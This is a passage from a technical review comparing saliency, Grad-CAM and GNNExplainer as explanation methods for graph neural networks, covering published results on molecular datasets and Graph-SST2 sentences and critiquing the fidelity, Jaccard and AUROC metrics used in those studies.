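A node mask avoids the problem because PyTorch Geometric starts node weights much closer to 0.5. With all three weights near 0.5, b's first channel is clearly active, and from almost every start the search raises a's weight relative to the other two. For this graph, GNNExplainer finds the right node reliably but the right edge only some of the time.

GNNExplainer's results on real molecules similarly depend on its starting point. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (*GNNX-BENCH*, 2023) ran it three times on the same trained network with different random seeds, keeping ten edges per graph. The Jaccard overlap between runs was 0.57 to 0.58 on MUTAG and 0.46 to 0.47 on Mutagenicity, so two runs shared about seven of their ten edges on MUTAG and about six on Mutagenicity. A typical MUTAG molecule has about twenty bonds, so two random choices of ten would share about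 five on average.

The quality of the explanations barely changed between runs, and Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist. But they judged quality mainly by sufficiency, the share of graphs that keep their predicted class. On the three-node graph, the best mask and the empty mask both get the maximum sufficiency score, so sufficiency can stay stable even when some runs end in a much poorer optimum.

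### What three nodes cannot show

The example shows that correctly computed explanations of one prediction can identify different nodes as most important, and that GNNExplainer can give different explanations from different random starts. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the weights and features were chosen to produce these differences. If a's first feature were 4 instead of 3, the starting point would no longer lie on the boundary, and only about a quarter of random starts would lead to the empty mask.

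Some failures would only appear in a different network. For example, saturation can make saliency miss a decisive feature completely, but that does not happen here because no gradient in the node table is zero.

Distribution shift can't arise either, because nobody trained this network, so there are no training graphs for an input to differ from. The fidelity scores therefore have a clear meaning here that they lack for a trained molecule classifier. A typical molecule also has too many edge sets to try them all and check whether GNNExplainer found the best one.

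## Results on molecules

Saliency, Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer have each performed best in at least one published comparison on molecules. The results conflict partly because researchers used different metrics, and partly because some chemical patterns suit one method better than another. The earliest comparisons, from 2019, are now mainly of historical interest.

### The first test of GNNExplainer

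Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer outperformed a gradient baseline and an attention baseline by 17.1% on average across four artificial tasks, none involving molecules. In each task, a GNN labels the nodes of a large graph, and an explainer had to score the edges of a planted pattern, such as the houses in BA-Shapes, higher than the other edges. GNNExplainer's largest lead, up to 43.0%, was on Tree-Grid, where the patterns are three-by-three grids attached to a binary tree.

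The baselines were not strong. The attention weights came from a separately trained GAT, not the network that GNNExplainer explained, and were the same for every node's prediction. The gradient baseline differentiated the training loss with respect to the adjacency matrix, the table of which nodes are joined. When Kasanishi and colleagues compared the methods on BA-Shapes in 2021, saliency found slightly more of the house edges than GNNExplainer did. GNNExplainer's original lead may therefore depend on how one computes the gradient scores.

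Ying and colleagues showed only example pictures from the set of 4,337 molecules. GNNExplainer highlighted a carbon ring together with NH₂ and NO₂ groups, while both baselines missed the ring. A few pictures can't establish how often this happens, and since carbon rings occur in both classes, missing one isn't clearly a mistake. In another picture, GNNExplainer's feature mask picked out carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, which Ying and colleagues counted as correct. But these are also the most common elements in organic molecules, so a mask made by selecting common elements, without using the network, would look just as good.

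### Fidelity on BBBP, BACE and TOX21

In 2019, Pope and colleagues compared saliency and Grad-CAM on three molecular datasets, but did not include GNNExplainer. The labels indicate whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier (BBBP), inhibits the human enzyme β-secretase (BACE) or activates the oestrogen receptor (TOX21). They used a three-layer GCN with an average readout.

Saliency appears to score higher than Grad-CAM on fidelity in all three datasets: 0.19 against 0.17 on BBBP, 0.38 against 0.36 on BACE, and 0.53 against 0.11 on TOX21. This fidelity score is calculated by removing every atom with an importance score above 0.01.

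However, the two methods removed very different amounts of each molecule. Pope and colleagues rescaled the scores to add up to 1 over all atoms and both classes. For a molecule of 25 atoms, the 50 scores average 0.02, so an atom needs only half the average score to pass the threshold. With saliency, more than 99.7% of atoms counted as important for at least one class, and the maps for the two classes were almost identical. Saliency's fidelity is therefore close to the accuracy lost by erasing the whole molecule, which doesn't depend on how saliency ranks the atoms.

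Grad-CAM's two maps hardly overlapped and together covered 91% to 95% of the atoms, so each covered a little under half on average. Removing about half as many atoms caused nearly the same fall on BBBP and BACE, so Grad-CAM did much better than it appears from the raw figures. This still isn't strong evidence, because the comparison has no random baseline and removing a random half of the atoms might have done as well. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, which passes relevance backwards through the network's positive weights, reached 0.18 on BBBP with only about 30% of the atoms per map.

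The TOX21 result deserves the least weight. Only 13% of those molecules are active, and the network was poor at finding them, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.35 (random guessing gives 0.13). The fall of 0.53 is too large to come mainly from active molecules that the network no longer recognised. The network probably labelled many inactive molecules active once they were nearly empty, which is an effect of distribution shift.

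### Why Grad-CAM won on contrastivity

Pope and colleagues nevertheless preferred Grad-CAM, mainly for its contrastivity, the share of marked atoms that appear in only one class's map. Grad-CAM scored almost exactly 100% on all three datasets, while saliency scored below 1%. They argue that the explanation for why a molecule is toxic should differ from the explanation for why it is harmless, and that saliency's low score makes it unsuitable for explaining a particular class. They recommend Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size.

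The requirement is reasonable, but the test largely measures how each formula treats signs. The version of saliency tested discards negative gradient entries, so an atom with 75 features scores zero for a class only if none of its 75 gradient entries is positive. This almost never happens, so nearly every atom has a positive score for both classes, whatever the network has learned.

Grad-CAM sums each atom's signed contributions before applying ReLU. In a two-class network, training with cross-entropy changes the two classes' output weights by equal and opposite amounts, so the weights tend to become opposites. An atom with a positive total for one class then has a negative total for the other, and after ReLU it appears in only one class's map. As the three-node example showed, even random signed scores would get a perfect score when the two logits are exact opposites.

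A fairer comparison would use gradient times input, followed by ReLU, for the input-level method. This version would probably also score close to 100%, in which case contrastivity would give no reason to prefer the last layer over the input. The result is still a good reason not to use an unsigned gradient norm to explain why a model predicts one class rather than another.

Pope and colleagues also counted which connected groups of atoms Grad-CAM marked most often. The top groups included amides, sulfonamides and trichloromethyl groups, which a chemist would recognise, though the researchers left it to experiments to confirm that these groups matter.

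### Molecules labelled by a rule

Later studies avoid uncertain chemistry by using labels that follow a known rule. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* credits three such datasets to *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling et al., 2020). Benzene has 12,000 molecules, labeled by whether they contain a benzene ring. In Fluoride-Carbonyl, a positive molecule contains both fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). In Alkane-Carbonyl, it contains both an unbranched carbon chain and a carbonyl group. Researchers still use all three datasets, for example in *NICE*.

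Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, tested saliency, Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer and random scores on Benzene, Fluoride-Carbonyl and a version of Mutagenicity that they call MUTAG. They cut Mutagenicity from 4,337 molecules to 1,768, keeping those whose label matches the presence or absence of chosen toxic groups, such as NH₂ and NO₂. This makes the ground truth more believable, but the results may not hold for the excluded molecules. The results also can't be compared directly with those of Amara and colleagues, whose MUTAG has about 3,000 compounds.

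The network was a three-layer GIN with 16 channels, and each explanation kept the top 25% of the graph. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by Jaccard overlap with the ground truth. If a molecule has several valid explanations, such as two benzene rings, the score is the overlap with the best-matching one. This can penalise a sensible explanation. For example, one that marks three atoms in one ring and two in another scores at most 0.375, although all five atoms belong to benzene rings.

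Their second metric, unfaithfulness, compares the network's output $f(G)$ for the whole graph with its output $f(S)$ when only the selected part keeps its original features:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = 1 - e^{-KL(f(G)\,\|\,f(S))}$$

$KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. If the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the unfaithfulness is about 0.31. Like Fidelity-, unfaithfulness measures only sufficiency, and lower is better.

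*B-XAIC Dataset* is larger and has better checks, but doesn't test Grad-CAM. It contains 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds, with seven yes-or-no tasks:

- whether the molecule contains boron, phosphorus or a halogen (three separate tasks)
- whether it contains indole, a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring with one nitrogen
- whether it contains any of 480 structures, known as PAINS, that cause false positives in drug screening
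- whether it has more than four rings
- whether it has a ring of more than six atoms

The main results are for a GIN, whose weighted F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were between 92.9% and nearly 100%. These scores overstate its performance on large rings, which only 5.7% of molecules have. Giving equal weight to molecules with and without a large ring lowers the F1 score on that task to 70%.

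### Checking that the network uses the rule

*B-XAIC Dataset* replaced the ground-truth atoms with carbon and ran the GIN again. Its F1 score against the original labels fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron, from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole and from 94.0% to 39.6% for PAINS. The network also detected boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole almost perfectly in artificial molecules made from random combinations of atoms.

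This is convincing for the three single-element tasks. It is weaker for indole because eight of the nine ring atoms are already carbon, so the replacement changes only the nitrogen. The test shows that the network's prediction depends on the nitrogen, but not that it depends on the other eight atoms individually. An explainer that gave the nitrogen the highest score and every other atom the same lower score would have an AUROC of only 0.56, even though it found the one atom that the test shows to matter.

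The researchers also computed the GIN's exact Shapley values for 22 to 100 small molecules per task by running the network on every subset of atoms. These values matched the ground truth almost perfectly on the simpler tasks, but much less well on PAINS and large rings. For some PAINS molecules the AUROC was only 0.10, so the atoms that most influenced the network's output were mostly outside the expected structure. Deleting atoms can distort the network's behaviour, which may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a low score on these two tasks isn't good evidence that an explainer has misdescribed the network.

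### The scores side by side

The table gives the main results for all three methods. A dash means that the study did not report the score.

| Test and data | Network | Saliency | Grad-CAM | GNNExplainer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fall in accuracy (higher is better), Pope and colleagues** | | | | | |
| BBBP | GCN | 0.19 | 0.17 | – | – |
| BACE | GCN | 0.38 | 0.36 | – | – |
| TOX21 | GCN | 0.53 | 0.11 | – | – |
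| **Jaccard overlap (higher is better), Agarwal and colleagues** | | | | | |
| Mutagenicity, 1,768 molecules | GIN | 0.022 | 0.085 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| Benzene | GIN | 0.122 | 0.291 | 0.129 | 0.108 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | GIN | 0.132 | 0.005 | 0.094 | 0.087 |
| **Unfaithfulness (lower is better), Agarwal and colleagues** | | | | | |
| Mutagenicity, 1,768 molecules | GIN | 0.598 | 0.672 | 0.618 | 0.590 |
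| Benzene | GIN | 0.262 | 0.551 | 0.444 | 0.513 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | GIN | 0.210 | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0.440 |
| **AUROC (higher is better), *B-XAIC Dataset*** | | | | | |
| Atoms, seven tasks | GIN | 0.85 | – | 0.67 | – |
| Bonds, four tasks | GIN | 0.67 | – | 0.59 | – |

The Jaccard scores for Mutagenicity are very low for every method. A quarter of a 29-atom molecule is about seven atoms, so if the ground truth is a single nitro group of three atoms, the best possible score is 0.43. Choosing seven atoms at random would score about 0.085 on average, about twice the reported 0.044. This would make sense if the reported average includes non-mutagenic molecules, which score zero because they have no correct atoms to find.

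If the paper's error ranges are standard errors, as their size suggests, Grad-CAM's score of 0.085 is about three standard errors above the random baseline. Saliency's score is more than two standard errors below the baseline, and GNNExplainer's can't be distinguished from it. So only Grad-CAM shows any sign of finding the toxic groups, and even its score is far below 0.43.

### Grad-CAM does well on rings

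Grad-CAM's Jaccard score on Benzene is more than twice that of saliency or GNNExplainer. Grad-CAM also found more of the ring bonds than the other two methods in the QM9 experiment by Kasanishi and colleagues, which used a different network and metric.

This is probably because Grad-CAM's last-layer scores blur neighbouring atoms together. Most neighbours of a ring atom are also in the ring, so the blurring does little harm there. In Fluoride-Carbonyl, a fluorine atom's only neighbour is a carbon that isn't part of the ground truth unless it also belongs to the carbonyl group. Blurring can move the score from the fluorine to that carbon.

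Blurring alone doesn't easily explain Grad-CAM's score of 0.005, though, because random scores get 0.087. To do so much worse than random, Grad-CAM must have missed the correct atoms almost every time. SubgraphX, which searches for a single connected piece of the graph, also scored only 0.008. This suggests the data are partly responsible, since the fluorine and the carbonyl group can be far apart.

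The implementation may also be responsible. The usage example in Agarwal and colleagues' paper passes a loss function to their Grad-CAM. If the code takes gradients of the loss rather than the class score, the signs are reversed, and ReLU keeps the atoms that count against the class. This would help to explain the Fluoride-Carbonyl result, but it would make the good result on Benzene harder to explain. Users of their library can check the sign on a simple network first.

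### Accuracy and faithfulness give opposite rankings

Grad-CAM had the highest Jaccard score of all nine methods on Mutagenicity and the second highest on Benzene, but the worst unfaithfulness on all three datasets. Integrated gradients, by contrast, had the best unfaithfulness on Benzene, at 0.182, but its Jaccard score of 0.044 was less than half that of random scores. The dataset and network are the same in each case, so the metric must reverse the ranking.

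One explanation is that the GIN doesn't detect benzene from the six ring atoms together. Integrated gradients might then correctly identify the atoms the network uses, even if the rule marks different ones. Another is distribution shift, because the network never trained on molecules in which three-quarters of the atoms have blank features. If blank features push its output towards one class, a selection of atoms can preserve that prediction without containing the evidence for it. Replacing ring atoms, as in *B-XAIC Dataset*, would help decide between the two.

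Saliency's low unfaithfulness on Benzene and Fluoride-Carbonyl is therefore weaker evidence for its explanations than it appears. The quarter of the molecule that saliency selects often preserves the output, and does so much better than a random selection. But integrated gradients preserved the output even better on Benzene while mostly missing the rings. On Mutagenicity, none of the three main methods beat random scores on unfaithfulness.

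### Saliency usually matches or beats GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer does not clearly outperform saliency at finding the correct atoms in any of these quantitative tests on molecules. Its Jaccard score is similar to saliency's on Mutagenicity and Benzene and lower on Fluoride-Carbonyl. *B-XAIC Dataset* reports an atom AUROC of 0.67 for GNNExplainer and 0.85 for saliency. GNNExplainer also scores lower on harder tasks, such as PAINS, where it gets 0.63 and saliency gets 0.79.

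Even 0.67 may overstate what GNNExplainer found. Random scores have an average AUROC of 0.5, but GraphMask, which also learns masks, scored 0.66 on all six network designs in the benchmark. Because GraphMask's score was the same for such different networks, it probably depends little on what each network learned. GNNExplainer scored only 0.01 higher on the GIN. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.54 for GNNExplainer and 0.50 for GraphMask, so anyone quoting these figures should state the version. Saliency's score changed much less between versions, from 0.82 to 0.85.

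It is harder to explain why saliency did so well here and so poorly in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments. The metrics may be part of the reason, since AUROC uses the whole ranking while Jaccard overlap depends only on which atoms reach the top quarter. The tasks also differ. Three of the seven involve finding single atoms of particular elements, which suits a method that uses the input features directly. But saliency barely beat random scores on Benzene, where the labels also follow a simple rule, and it scored 0.70 on large rings in the other benchmark. The rest of the difference may come from the networks and from how each study reduces gradients to one score per atom. Running one saliency implementation on both sets of networks would separate these causes.

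The gap between saliency and GNNExplainer depends on the network design. With a GCN, saliency scored 0.84 and GNNExplainer 0.67, much as with the GIN. With a GAT, the scores were 0.79 and 0.76. The GAT was a much weaker classifier on the structural tasks, with weighted F1 scores of 67% on indole and 65% on PAINS, so its results are less reliable evidence of which explainer finds the right atoms.

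### GNNExplainer looks better on bonds than on atoms

GNNExplainer was designed to score edges, so judging it by atoms may disadvantage it. For the GIN, its gap to saliency shrinks from 0.18 on atoms to 0.08 on bonds, although the bond results leave out the three single-element tasks. On the large-ring task, GNNExplainer scores 0.60 on bonds and saliency scores 0.61.

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar result on artificial graphs containing house-shaped patterns. GNNExplainer's node masks had a Jaccard score of 0.102, below the 0.148 for random scores, while its edge masks scored 0.152, slightly above the random 0.135. They didn't include edge scores from saliency, so the comparison doesn't show whether GNNExplainer or saliency is better on edges.

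*GraphSVX* (2021), which introduced an explainer based on Shapley values, notes that MUTAG's ground truth favours methods that score edges. A ranking that mixes node-based and edge-based methods on this dataset may therefore partly reflect whether each method scores nodes or edges.

### Molecules with nothing to find

Most molecules in *B-XAIC Dataset* contain no boron, so no particular atom explains the answer "no boron". In such cases, the benchmark tests whether an explainer gives all atoms similar scores. An explanation fails if any atom's score lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third.

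GNNExplainer does better than saliency on this test. With the GIN, 68% of molecules passed on atoms and 56% on bonds for GNNExplainer, compared with 51% and 30% for saliency. Saliency therefore often highlights a few atoms when the pattern is absent, and a user who looks only at the picture could mistake them for evidence.

A failure doesn't prove that an explainer is wrong about the network. Gradients measure sensitivity, and a network can correctly predict "no boron" while being more sensitive to changes at some atoms than at others. The pass rates also depend on the threshold. Raising it from 1.5 to 3 times the interquartile range increases the pass rates on atoms to 98% for GNNExplainer and 88% for saliency.

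A method can also pass easily without using any information about the network. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would almost never produce an outlier in a molecule of 35 atoms, so nearly every molecule would pass. Their AUROC on molecules that contain the pattern would be about 0.5, so they would average roughly 0.75 across the two tests. Saliency and GNNExplainer both average 0.68. The average is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them, and the researchers treat it only as a summary.

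## Results on Graph-SST2 and from studies covering both kinds of data

On sentences, Grad-CAM beats GNNExplainer by a wide margin in the main published benchmark. Yuan and colleagues, who built Graph-SST2, compared seven explainers with random scores on six datasets: three sets of sentences, the BBBP molecules and two artificial sets. They used the probability versions of Fidelity+ and Fidelity-, and compared methods at equal sparsity. At a sparsity of 0.7, where an explanation keeps 30% of the graph, the results were:

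| | Graph-SST2, Fidelity+ | Graph-SST2, Fidelity- | BBBP, Fidelity+ | BBBP, Fidelity- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.315 | −0.029 | 0.452 | −0.017 |
| GNN-GI | 0.257 | 0.015 | 0.305 | 0.004 |
| DeepLift | 0.245 | −0.018 | 0.304 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | −0.007 | 0.204 | 0.046 |
| PGExplainer | 0.189 | 0.085 | 0.146 | 0.118 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.086 | 0.175 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.095 | 0.199 | 0.106 | 0.165 |
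| Random | 0.092 | 0.275 | 0.121 | 0.217 |

On Graph-SST2, removing the part of a sentence that Grad-CAM selects lowers the predicted probability by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.09 for a random selection. Keeping only that part leaves the probability almost unchanged. For GNNExplainer, the drop after removal (Fidelity+) is just 0.004 larger than for a random selection, and the table has no error ranges, so this isn't evidence that GNNExplainer does better than random. The pattern is the same on the other two sentence datasets, where GNNExplainer beat random scores by 0.002 on Graph-SST5 and 0.011 on Graph-Twitter, while Grad-CAM beat them by 0.070 and 0.108.

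These experiments don't include plain saliency or MUTAG. The method in the table most similar to saliency is GNN-GI, which applies gradient times input to the paths that messages take through the network's layers. Its Fidelity+ is slightly higher than Grad-CAM's on Graph-SST2 and much higher on BBBP, so signed gradients probably do well on sentences. A plain gradient norm could do much worse, because it ignores the direction of the effect and the word's own vector.

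### Sufficient but not necessary

GNNExplainer's Fidelity- was better than random on all six datasets, but its Fidelity+ was below random on BBBP. This is to be expected, because GNNExplainer's loss rewards only sufficiency.

The gap between the two measures may be wider for sentences. Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *FlowX* that sentences in Graph-SST2 contain redundant sentiment, so one or two keywords can be enough for a prediction, but changing it requires removing many words. An explainer that marks just one of those keywords can therefore get a Fidelity+ near zero, as can one that marks only one of two interchangeable nitro groups.

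This only partly explains GNNExplainer's poor results, because Grad-CAM also had a far better Fidelity- on Graph-SST2 (−0.007, compared with 0.199 for GNNExplainer). Grad-CAM preserved the prediction better even though it doesn't search for a subgraph that preserves it, as GNNExplainer does.

### The advice on baselines

Yuan and colleagues recommend SubgraphX as a baseline for future studies in all cases, and GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as baselines only for node classification. The evidence for GNNExplainer on node classification is good but comes from artificial graphs. On BA-Shapes, its Fidelity+ was 0.293, compared with 0.188 for random scores. On BA-Community, which joins two BA-Shapes graphs, its AUROC of 0.92 was the highest of five methods.

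SubgraphX's first place calls for some caution, since several of the same researchers invented the method. It searches for a connected subgraph with a high Shapley value, which it estimates by setting the features of excluded nodes to zero and rerunning the network. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, also computes fidelity by zeroing features. The search therefore optimises something close to what fidelity measures. SubgraphX is also slow, taking 78 seconds per BBBP molecule compared with 16 for GNNExplainer.

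The benchmark paper also describes Grad-CAM and DeepLift as not very stable across datasets, and attributes this to their origin in image classification. The results support this description better for DeepLift, which fell below random on both artificial datasets. Grad-CAM beat random scores on both measures on all five datasets where Yuan and colleagues applied it, but its distance from the best method varied. Its Fidelity+ was 90% of SubgraphX's on Graph-SST5 and 45% on BBBP.

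### An explained sentence

The SubgraphX paper shows how four methods explained the predictions of a three-layer GAT on Graph-SST2. The GAT correctly classified a negative review that begins "none of this violates the letter of behan's book" and then says the book's spirit and "ribald, full-throated humor" are missing. SubgraphX marked the phrase "missing is its spirit". The other methods, including GNNExplainer, marked words such as "none of this" and "violates".

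Yuan and colleagues count this as a success for SubgraphX because a human reader would regard "missing" as the keyword, but the GAT may have relied on other words. It could well have used "None" and "violates", which sound negative by themselves. BERT's contextual word vectors make this even harder to determine, since the vector for "violates" may already encode the complaint that follows. Zeroing each phrase in turn and comparing the predictions would show which one mattered more to the GAT.

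GNNExplainer does better on another review, a negative one that the GAT wrongly classified as positive. Both it and SubgraphX marked the words "truly going to inspire", which explains the mistake. In *DEGREE*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2023) show what appears to be the same review, misclassified by a three-layer GCN. Their method, which tracks how much of each layer's output comes from a chosen group of nodes, also scored the "inspire" phrase as positive. They conclude that the GCN missed the "if" that makes the praise hypothetical. Agreement between three methods across two networks is more convincing than one method's explanation, although the evidence still comes from only one sentence.

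### Saliency and GNNExplainer on both kinds of data

None of the papers cited here reports scores for saliency, Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer on both MUTAG and Graph-SST2, so the comparison has to combine separate results.

*DEGREE* compares gradients with GNNExplainer on the 4,337 molecules of Mutagenicity, which it calls MUTAG. The ground truth was the nitrogen–hydrogen and nitrogen–oxygen bonds of mutagenic molecules. Gradients had an AUROC of 0.787 and GNNExplainer 0.742. Gradients also did better in most other tests on molecules, but the gap here is modest. Feng, Liu and colleagues give no error ranges for these two methods, and their own method's score had one of about ±0.03. The GCN being explained was also only 77% accurate on test molecules, so it may not have relied on those bonds consistently. They did not score either method on Graph-SST2.

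*FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about gradients on sentences. The method's first stage slightly weakens one message in one layer and records the absolute change in the logit. For a slight enough weakening, this change is proportional to the absolute derivative with respect to that message's weight, so the stage approximates edge saliency computed separately for each layer. FSX then uses the highest-scoring messages to choose a subgraph and ranks its nodes with a variant of Shapley values.

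With a three-layer GIN, FSX had a higher Fidelity+ than GNNExplainer on BBBP, ClinTox (another molecular dataset), Graph-SST2 and Graph-Twitter. Feng, Yang and colleagues don't score the first stage separately, so the advantage may come from the later ranking. They also describe the advantage as most pronounced on synthetic datasets, although all four datasets are real.

*GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports results for GNNExplainer on both MUTAG and Graph-SST2. Its metric, H-Fidelity, is the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and Fidelity- after both are adjusted for sparsity. With a GCN, GNNExplainer scored 0.475 on MUTAG, the second lowest of six methods, and 0.485 on Graph-SST2, the lowest. The paper's own method, also called GStarX, scored 0.617 and 0.552. GNNExplainer was second lowest both with a GIN on MUTAG and with a GAT on 30 Graph-SST2 sentences.

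These scores are less comparable than they look, because Zhang and colleagues report each method's best result from eight sparsity levels. One method's score may come from explanations that keep half the graph and another's from explanations that keep 15%. They also report no random baseline, so a reader can't tell whether 0.48 is better than chance, or by how much.

For comparison with GStarX's scores, Zhang and colleagues also report the average entropy of uniform scores, which is the logarithm of the number of nodes. The value for Graph-SST2 is 2.87, equivalent to about 18 words, which confirms that the explained sentences are longer than the dataset's average. A sparsity of 0.7 therefore leaves five or six words. The value for MUTAG is 2.86, or about 17 atoms, which identifies the dataset as the 188-molecule set.

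### Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer on MUTAG

For a comparison of Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer on MUTAG itself, the best source is Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*. They introduce SeeExplainer, which divides a graph into clusters and measures how the prediction changes when it removes each cluster or each edge between clusters. Their score is Fidelity+ minus Fidelity-, averaged over five sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9. Higher is better, and the figures are percentages:

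| | Grad-CAM | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GIN | 12.3 | 1.1 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 16.3 | 5.5 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 18.7 | 12.7 |
| IMDB-BINARY, GIN | −4.0 | 14.9 |
| IMDB-BINARY, GCN | 3.8 | 11.1 |

With four more molecular datasets included, Grad-CAM led in 11 of 12 comparisons. GNNExplainer led on IMDB-BINARY, a dataset of actor networks, and on two of the three protein datasets.

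With the GCN, GNNExplainer and DeepLift scored within 0.7 points of each other on all ten datasets, even though they work in completely different ways. With the GIN, they differed by as much as 82 points. The close agreement on the GCN suggests that the code had a mistake or that both methods' scores contained little information about the network. The GIN results are therefore better evidence, and they also show a larger lead for Grad-CAM on MUTAG and Mutagenicity.

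SeeExplainer scored 64.2 on MUTAG with the GIN, but this figure isn't comparable with the others. The method returns the same subgraph whatever sparsity the user requests, which Chen and colleagues present as a sign of stability. It therefore didn't have to meet the size limits that applied to Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer. This doesn't affect the comparison between those two.

Two more papers report their results on this question only as curves. *FlowX* tests both Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer on Graph-SST2 and four molecular datasets, but not on MUTAG. The SubgraphX paper tests GNNExplainer on Graph-SST2 and, with both a GCN and a GIN, on MUTAG. SubgraphX had higher fidelity than GNNExplainer in all three cases. The MUTAG results cover the whole dataset, including molecules the networks were trained on.

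### Who sets up the baselines

The papers that introduced SubgraphX, DEGREE, GStarX, FlowX, FSX and SeeExplainer each report that the new method generally outperforms GNNExplainer. The researchers who proposed each method also chose the network, the sparsity levels, how to remove nodes and how much to tune the older methods. Feng, Liu and colleagues kept every baseline's default settings. Chen and colleagues tuned the depth and width of their networks but mention no tuning of the explainers.

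Fidelity scores can depend heavily on the experimental setup. GNNExplainer's fidelity on BBBP was 0.19 in the SubgraphX paper and 0.106 in the later benchmark, although the same research group produced both. The first figure comes from only 50 molecules, so chance may account for part of the difference.

The studies are also not fully independent, because the benchmark, *FlowX* and *FSX* all used the DIG library's implementation of GNNExplainer. A bug or a poor default setting there would lower GNNExplainer's results in all three.

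Comparisons between Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer are more trustworthy than comparisons of either with a new method, because the researchers running the test did not develop either one. A new method's lead over GNNExplainer on Graph-SST2 is especially weak evidence in its favour, since random scores had almost the same Fidelity+ as GNNExplainer in the benchmark.

### Why GNNExplainer might do badly on sentences

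The edge mask is the most obvious possible cause, because it has little influence on the prediction if most of the evidence lies in the word vectors. None of these papers tests this by running the classifier without edges.

Results on other graphs give this explanation some support. The actors in IMDB-BINARY have no features of their own, so any evidence lies in the edges, and GNNExplainer beat Grad-CAM on that dataset. Zhang and colleagues also show a mutagenic molecule for which GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups. Keeping just those atoms raised the predicted probability by 0.234, compared with 0.143 for the complete groups. An edge mask can't make that selection, because every nitrogen–oxygen bond includes the nitrogen.

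But PGExplainer also produces an edge mask, and on Graph-SST2 its Fidelity+ was twice GNNExplainer's and its Fidelity- was less than half of GNNExplainer's. PGExplainer trains one small network on many graphs to predict each edge's importance from the vectors of the nodes it joins, while GNNExplainer starts a new search from random weights for every sentence. An edge mask can therefore do better on these sentences than GNNExplainer's did. PGExplainer may have done better because it uses the word vectors directly.

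Weak optimisation is the next possible cause, because DIG's default search is too short to remove the influence of the random starting values. None of these studies reports a longer search on Graph-SST2, which would test this. A longer search might not fix the ranking, because a converged mask tends to keep only the sign of each edge's gradient, as He, Mishne and colleagues showed for simple networks.

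*FlowX* comes closest to a controlled test. Gui and colleagues built a variant called FlowMask, which keeps GNNExplainer's objective but learns a weight for each path that a message can take through the layers. On Graph-SST2, FlowMask had a better Fidelity- than GNNExplainer but a similar Fidelity+, so a finer mask may help find sufficient evidence but not more of the necessary evidence. Gui and colleagues describe the finer mask as the only difference between the methods. However, FlowMask also normalises its scores and adds random noise to the mask, which they use elsewhere to help a search escape local optima. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

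Converting edges to nodes may also lower GNNExplainer's fidelity. The SubgraphX paper selects the words at both ends of every important edge. If the decisive word is "dull" and its only edge leads to "film", an explanation can't include "dull" without also including "film". With a limit of five words, two separate edges use up four, and half of those may be irrelevant. Grad-CAM scores words directly, so it doesn't have this problem. Conversion is a less convincing reason for GNNExplainer's poor result against random scores, because Yuan and colleagues assigned the random scores to edges too.

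Running GNNExplainer with a node mask on the same classifiers would remove the conversion and apply the search directly to the word vectors. PyTorch Geometric supports this, but none of these papers reports the result for Graph-SST2.

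## Settings that change the ranking, and how to run a fair comparison

Changing the network can be enough to reorder saliency, Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer. Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight GNN designs and six artificial datasets, four of which involve classifying whole graphs. In one of these four, Grid-House, a positive graph contains both a three-by-three grid and a five-node house, while a negative graph contains only one of them. With the nodes of the two patterns as ground truth, the AUROC scores on positive graphs were:

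| Network | Edge saliency | Grad-CAM | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Set2Set | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GraphConv | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

Each method ranks first on one network. The GCN and Set2Set networks have the same four message-passing layers, classifier sizes and accuracy (97%), but they differ in the readout. The GCN averages its node vectors, while Set2Set passes them to an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns how much weight to give each node.

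Saliency's score of 0.27 on Set2Set is too low to be noise, since random scores average 0.5. The gradients ranked most of the pattern below the rest of the graph. Grad-CAM had the same problem on GraphConv, a design that sums the neighbours' vectors and gives the node's own vector separate weights. Longa and colleagues report one trained network per design and give no error ranges, so another training run might change some of these scores.

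### Which networks are hard to explain

For graph classification, Longa and colleagues found the GCN easiest to explain on average and the GIN hardest, by both AUROC and fidelity. They suspect this is because researchers developed most explainers on GCNs. Another likely reason is that their GIN takes no edge weights, so they couldn't use edge saliency or integrated gradients on edges, the two methods that produced the best single results in the study.

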